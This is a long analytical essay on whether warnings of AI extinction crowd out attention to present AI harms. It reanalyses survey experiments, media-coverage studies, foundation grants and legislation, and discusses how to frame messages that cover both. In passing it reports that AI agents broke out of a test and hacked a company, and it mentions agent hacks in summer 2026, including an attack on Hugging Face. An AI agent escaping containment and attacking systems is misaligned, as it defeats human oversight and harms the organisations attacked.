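P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figures account for this. Only the first rise in the table remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

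Six of the seven effects are increases, which fits the idea that worries about AI reinforce one another rather than distract from one another. But the one decrease is also the largest effect in the table. In Study 2, people who had read about the end of humanity rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value 0.001 above the usual significance threshold. Study 3 had more participants and found a small increase instead.

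It is unclear whether the fall was real. Chance alone would produce a gap this big between the two results only about one time in a hundred, though anyone who looks for the biggest gap in a table will tend to find a surprising one. The studies differed in some ways that might explain the gap. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all the statements. But it isn't obvious why either difference would turn a fall into a rise.

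Significance ratings for present harms could also fall because people use the scale differently, even if they care as much as before. People judge how significant something would be by comparing it with other things, and five headlines about extinction set a very high standard. Someone who gave biased decisions an 8 before reading the headlines might give them a 7 afterwards because he now saves the top of the scale for extinction, though he is just as angry about biased decisions as he was before. In the same study, people rated immediate risks as *more* likely, which we wouldn't expect if they had lost interest in them. This explanation is only a guess, and a measure that doesn't depend on how people use a scale would be better.

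Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones. Their data show only that people rated immediate risks higher on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. As in the October poll, a higher rating for likelihood doesn't show greater concern. The equal ratings for impact are odd, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the impact question.

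When the paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction, said publicly that he had been wrong about the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason.

### How much distraction the experiments rule out

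A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study couldn't see it. Confidence intervals help to distinguish the two, because they show which effects are compatible with the data. Hoes and Gilardi plot intervals around the average ratings in Study 3, but the main text of the article has none for the effects of the headlines. It is possible to work out approximate ones from the effects and their P values. For impact in Study 3, a P of 0.45 means that the effect of 0.11 is about 0.755 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate). The 95 percent interval is therefore

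$$0.11\pm 1.96\times\frac{0.11}{0.755}\approx -0.18 \text{ to } 0.40.$$

The same calculation gives about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to 0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. Study 3 thus makes it unlikely that the headlines lowered any of these ratings by more than about 0.2 points on average, which is the drop that would result if one person in five lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs.

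The larger study alone shows no sign of distraction on the impact measure. Adding Study 2 with equal weight gives an average fall of about 0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05. On that weighting, a small fall is more likely than not.

The headlines could hardly displace more worry than they added, so the size of the increase also matters. On the ten-point capability scale in Study 3, existential ratings rose by 0.31, and immediate ratings are unlikely to have fallen by more than 0.11. So each extra point of alarm about catastrophe reduced concern about present harms by at most about a third of a point, and more probably increased it. This ratio is rough because the 0.31 is uncertain, but it counts heavily against a strict finite pool of worry, in which the loss would equal the gain.

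The adjustment for 69 hypotheses made it easier for Hoes and Gilardi to report no effect, since it turned a clear fall in Study 2 into a borderline one. Such adjustments guard against mistaking luck for a real effect, so they are less helpful when researchers are reporting the lack of one. Hoes and Gilardi are suitably careful in their summary of the results, where they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The paper's title omits that qualification, but Hoes restored it in the University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

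The choice of comparison may matter more than these statistical details. The control group read nothing, so the experiments measured the effect of adding alarming news about AI to what people already know. Mollick complains that people hear about extinction instead of jobs. Testing this requires comparing people who read existential headlines with people who read about immediate dangers. The experiments included both groups, but the main text does not include an estimate of the difference between them.

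The participants' exposure was also brief. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, and participants gave their ratings in the same survey. Months of coverage might have a different effect, or people might get used to it and return to their earlier opinions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people with much more exposure, the audience of a public event about extinction at Harvard, but their survey was about existential risk and couldn't detect a change in concern about anything else. One question repeated the 2023 extinction statement, which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters had agreed with in a YouGov poll that July. But people can agree with the statement without giving other dangers lower priority, because its wording makes extinction risk a priority "alongside" them.

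The participants were not a random sample of the public. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for gender and ideology, but people who take paid surveys may follow technology more closely than most people do. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair for these participants, but it doesn't guarantee that people unlike them would react the same way.

By February 2024 many participants must also have heard that AI might end humanity, since the extinction statement had made headlines around the world nine months earlier. If that news had already reduced their concern about present harms, it would have done so in the control group too, and the experiment would not have detected the effect. In 2024, AI agents had also not yet broken out of a test and hacked a company. A headline about losing control of AI now describes something that has partly happened, so it could frighten people more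 than it did then, and it could also make them more worried about ordinary hacking.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, with newer headlines or otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the question as contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but don't settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

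### When people have to choose

People can rate their concern about every risk highly on a scale from 1 to 10, but they often have to divide limited resources among those risks. Suppose a woman rates her concern about fraud at 8 and about extinction at 4. After reading some headlines, she raises extinction to 7 and leaves fraud at 8. Hoes and Gilardi's measure would show no change in her concern about fraud. But if she gives £100 a year to charities that work on AI and divides it between the two risks in proportion to her ratings, the amount for fraud falls from £67 to £53.

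That would be crowding out, and the ratings would not show it. But she might also decide that AI is a bigger problem than she thought and give £150 instead. Fraud would then get £80, more than before, although its share had fallen. People who believe in distraction tend to assume that the £100 is fixed, and people who think worries reinforce one another expect it to grow. Neither ratings of concern nor a question that only asks people to rank the two problems can show which group is right.

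Even specialists can rank risks quite differently when they choose their top concerns than when they rate severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated the severity of AI risks in the areas they knew, then picked the three of 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked twentieth for severity but eighth as a top concern. Part of the difference is that experts could pick risks outside their field. The picks were widely spread, with even the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, on only 26.8 percent of lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. But the study didn't test different messages, so it can't show whether a warning would have changed the experts' choices.

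A poll of American voters suggests that fear of extinction had displaced very few other concerns by the summer of 2026. The Argument (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, and 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent of all respondents listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and listed AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. This difference is not meaningful because the figures are rounded.

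Few voters included AI when listing two political issues, so fear of AI catastrophe probably didn't displace many other concerns from their lists. However, they were choosing among all political issues, not between fraud and extinction, and the poll took place three months before Coxon's post. Voters who listed AI might also have been thinking of their jobs.

A better experiment would randomly assign participants to read about extinction, fraud or something unrelated to AI, then give them a real choice: how to divide a sum of money between charities that work on each problem and one that has nothing to do with AI. Money moving from fraud to extinction would show crowding out, while money moving from the unrelated charity would show both AI problems gaining support together. Researchers could send the headlines every week for two months and repeat the choice after the last batch to see whether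 the effect builds up or wears off.

The same design would also show whether stories about present harms make people worry less about catastrophe, a question that gets much less discussion. People who fear extinction sometimes complain that they do, and there is no reason to assume the effect would be the same in both directions.

Some of the data may already exist. Besides the ratings, Hoes and Gilardi had participants in the first two studies rank risks by impact, and in Study 2 by likelihood too. They also asked about the importance of other social issues and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. They report that present harms remained people's top priorities even after the existential headlines, but the article's main text gives no figures for the rankings or the petition. Their data and code are in a public archive at Harvard, so anyone can check whether the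 rankings changed.

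## Checking for displacement in news, funding and law

Warnings of catastrophe could take newspaper space, grant money or parliamentary time away from present harms, even if Hoes and Gilardi are right that headlines about extinction do not reduce most people's worry about those harms.

### How issues compete

Political scientists use the word *agenda* for the issues people consider important at a given time. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that the news media help to set it. Heavy coverage influences what people think about more than what they conclude. Later findings are mixed, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). Bennett and Iyengar suggested in 2008 that the effect might have become minimal in the United States, because people can now pick outlets that match their interests. But Shehata and Strömbäck found that in Sweden, issues with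 more coverage still came to seem more important over time, except for issues low on the media's agenda.

Politicians respond to news coverage and reporters cover what politicians do, so a subject's small lead in attention can grow. For example, if an editor runs a story about rogue AI, a senator might respond with a bill, which reporters then cover. Each step takes news space or legislative time that another subject could have had.

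The dangers of AI compete for public attention with one another and with unrelated issues such as inflation and war, so a warning about an AI catastrophe may displace one of those issues instead of AI's present harms. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an autumn 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites Gallup polls in which about half a percent of Americans name AI, or advances in computers and technology generally, as the most important issue. Because AI is so low on the public agenda, a dramatic warning might increase attention to it enough that fraud and bias get more attention too, even if their share of the attention to AI shrinks.

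### Who gains from distant dangers

Some critics think the competition for attention is unfair because AI companies gain when debate turns to distant dangers. Companies lose nothing today from a rule about a superintelligence that nobody has built, but they could lose customers next month from a rule about biased hiring tools. Talk of enormous power also makes their products seem more impressive. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) shares Michael Burry's suspicion that AI companies want to raise their valuations before going public, but adds that it would be intellectually dishonest to call the risk zero.

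Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a different suspicion, that companies call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race that nobody can win. People can hold both suspicions at once, but then almost any statement a company makes will confirm one or the other, because a warning that attracts investors can be read as hype and one that slows development as a way to save money.

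The usual reply is that many people who warn of catastrophe also want binding rules, which companies have often fought. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made the largest developers adopt safety protocols against "critical harm". Developers could have written the protocols themselves, and The Nation (2024) traced their opposition to the enforcement provisions, which would have protected whistleblowers and eventually required outside auditors to review the protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large systems, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. Developers and industry groups also opposed new bills on AI catastrophes that California and New York considered in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

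This is good evidence that the industry did not simply want laws about catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that companies gain nothing from the subject, because a company could benefit from a long discussion of extinction and still oppose any resulting law.

Companies can also use the distraction hypothesis for their own ends. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to focus the public's attention on extinction by superintelligence. Members of Congress who lobbied against California's 2024 bill brought up problems such as workplace displacement. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A fair test for anyone who says one harm matters more is whether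 they support a binding rule on it.

OpenAI now passes that test for catastrophe, at least in words. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation, it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. The company may fear a catastrophe, or it may prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who warn of extinction may be sincere but wrong. But whether warnings cause displacement doesn't depend on motives. Even a sincere warning could keep legislators from taking up a bill on deepfakes.

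### Numbers and shares

Measuring present harms only as a share of AI stories can make them seem displaced from the news even when coverage of them has grown. Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 1,000 stories about AI in one year and 3,000 the next, and the share about present harms falls by a quarter, from 40 percent to 30 percent. The number of stories about present harms still rises from 400 to 900. If the newspapers published 100,000 stories on all subjects in each year, present harms also grew from 0.4 percent to 0.9 percent of all stories.

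The share of AI stories about present harms can fall even if stories about catastrophe displace no coverage of those harms. Suppose that 600 of the second year's stories are about extinction, and that newspapers would otherwise have run sports stories in their place. Without those 600, there would have been 2,400 AI stories, and the 900 on present harms would have been 37.5 percent of them. The share drops from 37.5 to 30 percent only because the extinction stories enlarge the total. The earlier part of the drop, from 40 to 37.5 percent, comes from other AI stories, perhaps about new products.

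A rising number of stories doesn't rule out displacement either. If editors published 900 stories on present harms in a year but would have published 1,100 without the extinction warnings, the warnings displaced 200 stories, even though coverage more than doubled. Archives don't include stories that were never published, so researchers have to estimate the number displaced from something comparable, such as coverage in newspapers that ignored the warnings.

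### What the news has covered

Extinction gets less coverage than complaints about its prominence might suggest. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of 27 countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and sort the negative effects of AI that each one described. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one negative effect, 50.6 percent covered societal risks, mainly economic damage and deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. 7.24 percent covered existential risks, which included loss of control.

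That is about 1,180 articles in nearly three years. Even if each had replaced an article on a present harm, the loss would be small compared with the 8,250 or so articles that covered societal risks. The real loss was probably smaller, because one article can cover both.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o's average accuracy score was 0.60, where 1 means no mistakes. For the categories in the results, it caught at least 70 percent of the cases that human readers had found. If it missed three in ten mentions of existential risk and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 10 percent. Allaham and colleagues could also download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so their sample leaves out much of what subscribers read. An average over 34 months can also hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction may have dominated coverage.

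A second study by the same researchers shows how much the results depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven types of risk, none of them catastrophe. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", together with chatbots whose safeguards break easily. In the United States, 20 percent of articles belonged to this category, but that figure would be badly misleading as the share about catastrophe. Within the category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote more about human extinction.

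Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent in left-leaning outlets, although they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They wrote less than left-leaning outlets about economic and environmental harm. So outlets that cover extinction more don't reliably cover present harms less, and an outlet's politics may explain its coverage of both.

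Studies that compare coverage before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 come closer to measuring change. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about a short-term risk, 11 about a long-term one and 32 not mainly about risk. Both kinds of risk got more attention after the launch, but the increase was much larger for short-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. The numbers are small, and each piece was classified by only one of the three coders. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample, whose headline translates as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", so a colleague classified it.

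*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) looked more closely, at individual sentences. Two people read 200 sentences about danger from before ChatGPT's launch and 200 from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other got similar results. The increase seemed to come from specific uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, so AI news in this sample became more frightening largely because of present harms.

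*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) provides an earlier baseline, analysing 208 articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from the year before the boom in generative AI. The newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts an earlier study by Ethan Fast and Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel. Their analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* had already found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with more hope for medicine.

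More recent counts resemble the invented example. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and of hazards that could lead to them. According to its website, incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation from January, described the number as rising and the share as stable. The presentation calculated the share out of AI-related events, which may explain the difference.

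Neither version isolates present harms. The monitor's entries include a warning by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. If every such prediction counts as a hazard, more warnings about the future could raise a total that people mistake for a measure of present damage.

Present harms also compete with each other for attention. TIME reported that recorded incidents of AI misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents of malicious use, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. A campaigner against biased algorithms may therefore have lost attention to fraud rather than to extinction. News coverage was already shifting between present harms before extinction was a common topic. According to the AI Incident Database, coverage of robot accidents declined sharply after 2018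 while stories about self-driving cars multiplied.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best recent case for displacement. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they write that the agent hacks of summer 2026 got only a smattering of headlines when they came to light, orders of magnitude less coverage than Coxon's resignation. They blame a warped media environment that favours stories about extinction over better-grounded concerns. But they also say the hacks got little attention because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

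The hacks came before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused the early silence about them. It may even have ended that silence, because many reports on his resignation mentioned the attack on Hugging Face as background. A weekly count of articles mentioning the attack, from July to October, would show whether his warning reduced or increased coverage of it.

### Grunewald's indicators, three years later

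In late 2023, Erich Grunewald tried to check the distraction hypothesis. He worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction. He found that critics and defenders were equally confident and that almost nobody cited data. He looked at five indicators from the months after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement had brought existential risk into the news. He considered each indicator weak alone, but concluded that together they gave some reason to think no displacement had occurred so far.

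President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which Grunewald took as evidence that warnings of extinction had not crowded out present harms. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Grunewald conceded that the British government's AI Safety Summit was some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four sessions on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk. But he thought an international meeting had good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

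Trump has since rescinded the order, removing its protections against bias along with its measures against catastrophe. That fits badly with the idea that one gains when the other loses. Congress's bills were poor evidence from the start, because a politician can introduce one with little effort or risk.

Grunewald used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, critics and organisations. For most, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in interest (a typical fluctuation) went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright. It also went with rises of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 for Emily Bender.

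He named copyright as the only possible case of displacement among present harms, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. So four of the 14 estimates were distinguishable from zero, two in each direction. His model assumed that the hidden causes of interest in each topic were unrelated, which he admitted was false, since one newspaper feature could lead readers to search for both Bender and extinction. Searches for 11 of the 14 topics rose after the spring, though something else may have caused the increase.

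Critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all saw sudden jumps. Reporters covering extinction risk need someone to quote against it, as they did again in September 2026. But follower counts are a poor measure of attention to present harms, because a person who follows Bender for ridiculing talk of doom may never read what she writes about wage theft.

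**Grants.** In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it added $1.33 million over three years, which raised its annual support to about $557,000 while both grants ran. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute also grew, from about $333,000 a year in the 2021 grant to $550,000 a year in the August 2023 grant. The MacArthur Foundation gave the institute $1 million over two years in 2021, but Grunewald listed no renewal. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

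These grants were weak evidence about displacement in 2023, because foundations often plan grants long in advance. Ford's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was due to end in August 2026, and its 2023 grant to Gebru's institute a year earlier. Foundations' decisions about whether to renew such grants, and for how much, would now be better evidence than the original awards.

It is also not obvious that much of the money for existential risk was diverted from work on present harms. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt criticises the influence of Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom she names as the biggest funders of existential risk and holds responsible for hundreds of organisations. But bias research could have lost their money to extinction risk only if they had been willing to fund it, and nothing in her account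 suggests that they were.

Grunewald was unconvinced by an argument sometimes used to defend people who warn about AI, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or vanishing birds. Most people who care about local environmental damage also care about the climate, whereas many critics of AI reject existential risk altogether. One could also argue that air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, deserved some of the attention that climate change received. Its share of deaths has fallen in rich countries over three decades, but it might have fallen faster with more attention.

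### Laws on catastrophe and on present harms

In October 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published a piece arguing that lawmakers were favouring industry-backed bills about catastrophe over everyday harms. "Industry-backed" fairly describes OpenAI's lobbying that September, but a year earlier the industry had opposed such bills in California and New York.

Legislation doesn't fit the argument very well. American states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Only a few concerned catastrophe, notably two laws, in California and New York, on the most powerful models. Among the far more modest laws, North Dakota's made it illegal to stalk someone with an AI-powered robot and Oregon's barred AI agents from using the title of registered nurse, according to the Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader*.

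Counting laws can mislead as badly as counting articles, because one difficult bill may take more of a committee's time than twenty easy ones. North Dakota's law against stalking people with robots, for example, probably addressed a rare problem. A defender of the *MIT Technology Review* argument could say that lawmakers pass minor laws about present harms and save their real effort for catastrophe. But some recent measures are hard to call minor. California passed a ban on letting AI alone decide to fire a worker, and the European Union banned AI-made intimate imagery of real people.

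Both measures have explanations unrelated to extinction. Unions have long wanted limits on automated management, and Democrats control California's legislature. The legislature normally finishes its work by the end of August in election years, so its members had probably voted before Coxon resigned. Disgust at apps that "undress" women and children in photographs may be the main reason for the European ban. The two measures show that lawmakers can act on present harms while catastrophe is in the news, but not how many more such laws there would have been without that coverage.

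The same European law also contains the strongest evidence for displacement. It postpones the duties of companies whose AI systems the EU classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Job applicants will therefore wait longer for protection against biased hiring systems.

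But the European Commission proposed this delay in November 2025, ten months before Coxon's post, and its stated concern was competitiveness. Companies lobbied for lighter rules, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late. If talk of catastrophe had caused the delay, one would expect the EU to have favoured its separate duties for the most capable models over its rules on hiring, whereas lobbying or fear of falling behind the United States and China should have put both under pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a broader retreat from regulation: Europe delayed and slimmed down its AI law, Britain's AI bill stalled, and Washington removed barriers for the industry.

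In American politics, the same people often work on both kinds of harm. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to protect children from chatbots and another to have the government evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports that legislators in at least four states, Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, put catastrophe and child safety into the same bill in 2026. Concern about one kind of harm may help legislators win votes for rules on the other.

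Others specialise, such as Senator Ed Markey's *AI accountability agenda*, which is devoted to harms that AI does today, including damage to workers, children and civil rights. Party may influence the mix of bills more than any competition for attention does. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* observes that Republican bills in Congress tend to regulate how companies develop AI models, while Democratic ones tend to target individuals who misuse them. A change of majority could therefore shift the mix even if concern about extinction stayed the same.

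### Data that could identify an effect

To show that warnings caused displacement, researchers need a comparison with places or people that the warnings hardly reached. Coxon's post is useful because it was sudden, and its date had nothing to do with that week's news about fraud or bias. Suppose newspapers that covered him heavily went from 50 stories a week on present harms to 44, while newspapers that barely mentioned him went from 40 to 39. The estimated effect is

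$$(44-50)-(39-40)=-5$$

stories a week. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups, such as a quiet week for scams. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, which researchers could check by comparing them over the preceding months. They should also go on counting until at least November, because an editor may hold a story about deepfakes for a fortnight and then print it.

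The articles would have to come from full archives, including paywalled ones, and coders would have to count an article towards both kinds of harm if it covers both. It would also help to record where each story appeared, because an article count doesn't detect the loss when coverage moves from page 1 to page 14.

The most informative funding records are rejected applications and the budgets from which foundations paid for new programmes, but foundations rarely publish either. With these records, researchers could check whether grants for present harms fell at foundations that began funding work on extinction, relative to similar foundations that never did. They could also check whether the new money came from other AI work or from another field, such as public health.

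Displacement is harder to check for in law, because the states that pass laws on AI catastrophe tend to be the ones that also regulate AI's present harms. Comparing California with a state that does neither would therefore make the two kinds of law seem to support each other. A comparison within one legislature avoids this problem. If the judiciary committee receives a large bill on catastrophe and the labour committee doesn't, and displacement is occurring, deepfake bills in the judiciary committee should get fewer hearings than in earlier years, while bills on automated firing in the labour committee should get about as many as before. Committee calendars are usually public, so someone could begin with the sessions that open in January 2027.

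## Composing and testing a message that covers both kinds of risk

Scientists, officials and campaigners have to address the public long before anyone can finish those comparisons. They can arrange their messages in four ways.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe alone | "AI could escape human control and kill billions of people." |
| Present harms alone | "Criminals are using AI to imitate voices and steal people's savings." |
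| Side by side | "Criminals are using AI to steal people's savings. Some researchers also fear that AI could escape human control." |
| Joined by a cause or remedy | "Companies release AI that no outsider has tested. Criminals profit from that now, and one day a powerful system could escape." |

The 2023 extinction statement is close to the first arrangement. It was short and clear, but critics took offence at what it left out. The AI researcher Mark Riedl said that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". Sætra and Danaher quote him in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) and list the main complaints about such warnings: that they are speculative, distract from real harms, are a ploy to avoid regulation, hold back AI's benefits, and feed hype. Adding a paragraph about fraud would answer only the complaint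 about distraction.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, prefer something close to the second arrangement. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, and say they take long-term risks seriously too. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars wanted more realistic stories about AI in everyday life because the familiar ones present it as either a salvation or a menace. Both papers offer informed opinions about what the public needs, but neither tested a message on the public.

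Some people who fear extinction also recommend starting with present harms, for tactical reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that AI safety campaigners have long worried that addressing ordinary concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. It suggests that jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may instead be the "gateway" to getting existential risk considered. But a campaigner who talks about jobs because the issue polls well, while mainly fearing extinction, is not being fully honest about why she is speaking, and listeners who find out may feel tricked.

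The International AI Safety Report presents both kinds of risk side by side. This lets a writer give each claim its own evidence and degree of certainty, so a reader can accept the part about fraud and doubt the rest. But readers of a short leaflet may wonder why it covers both subjects, and a writer who wants to answer that question has to connect them.

### Joining the two kinds of risk

Baum (2016) made an early attempt at such a message in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thought AI researchers concentrated on making systems more capable and gave too little attention to what the systems were for. As long as they built AI for its own sake, he argued, people worried about either short-term or long-term problems would face "an uphill battle". This shared cause explains some harms better than others. A careless developer may well produce both a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable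 agent, but carelessness doesn't explain why a thief deliberately clones a voice.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that researchers who study present problems and those who worry about the distant future have reasons to take each other's work seriously. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could greatly affect what happens later, so the second group should care about present problems. For example, a government that employs inspectors to audit recruitment software will already have inspectors when it needs to examine more dangerous systems. Those who work on present problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. The argument is sound as advice to researchers, but it doesn't show that the public will understand either risk better after hearing about both.

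People can also support the same remedy for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without resolving their deeper disagreements. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military AI as possible areas of overlap. A writer could recommend an audit law to both camps without claiming that bias and extinction are the same problem.

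Sætra and Danaher propose addressing both kinds of risk with the method companies use to manage hazards. A risk manager places each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but does less damage overall. The principle of *proportionality* means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level, and the principle of *alignment* means that responses to different risks should fit together. They compare this to a chemical company whose managers deal with spills this year and also prepare in case the whole business model fails.

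A company can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This list is useful for a public message because it separates admitting that a risk exists from demanding drastic action. Society can't transfer the risk of extinction to anyone, but it could acknowledge the risk and tolerate it for now.

Placing runaway AI on the grid requires an estimate of its likelihood, which is what people are arguing about. Sætra and Danaher call their placements tentative, but printing the grid in a leaflet would make "low likelihood" look like a finding. They also expect some critics to reject this approach. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru links the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. A better diagram won't persuade someone who thinks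 that merely discussing a risk serves the wrong people.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a closer connection, in which present harms are part of how a catastrophe happens. She calls the usual picture *decisive*, in which a superintelligence does something abrupt and enormous, and humanity dies or never recovers. In her *accumulative* alternative, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems that society depends on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where minor emissions add up to a significant total.

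Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them together to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to manage mass unemployment or an epidemic.

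A writer who accepts this account has good reason to discuss deepfakes and catastrophe together, but the evidence gets weaker with each step of the account. There is plenty of evidence that deepfakes deceive people, less that they damage trust throughout society, and none from experience that such damage ends in permanent collapse. Societies have also recovered from terrible combinations of war, disease and unemployment. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for her scenario. She notes that not every social risk has existential implications, so a leaflet claiming that biased hiring software could end civilisation would misuse her argument.

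Presenting a wrongful arrest mainly as a step towards collapse also has a moral drawback. It suggests that the arrest would matter less if civilisation survived, though the person arrested would be harmed just the same.

### The objection that joining blurs different problems

In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from Gebru's. A reader can find this dismissive and still agree that the concerns differ.

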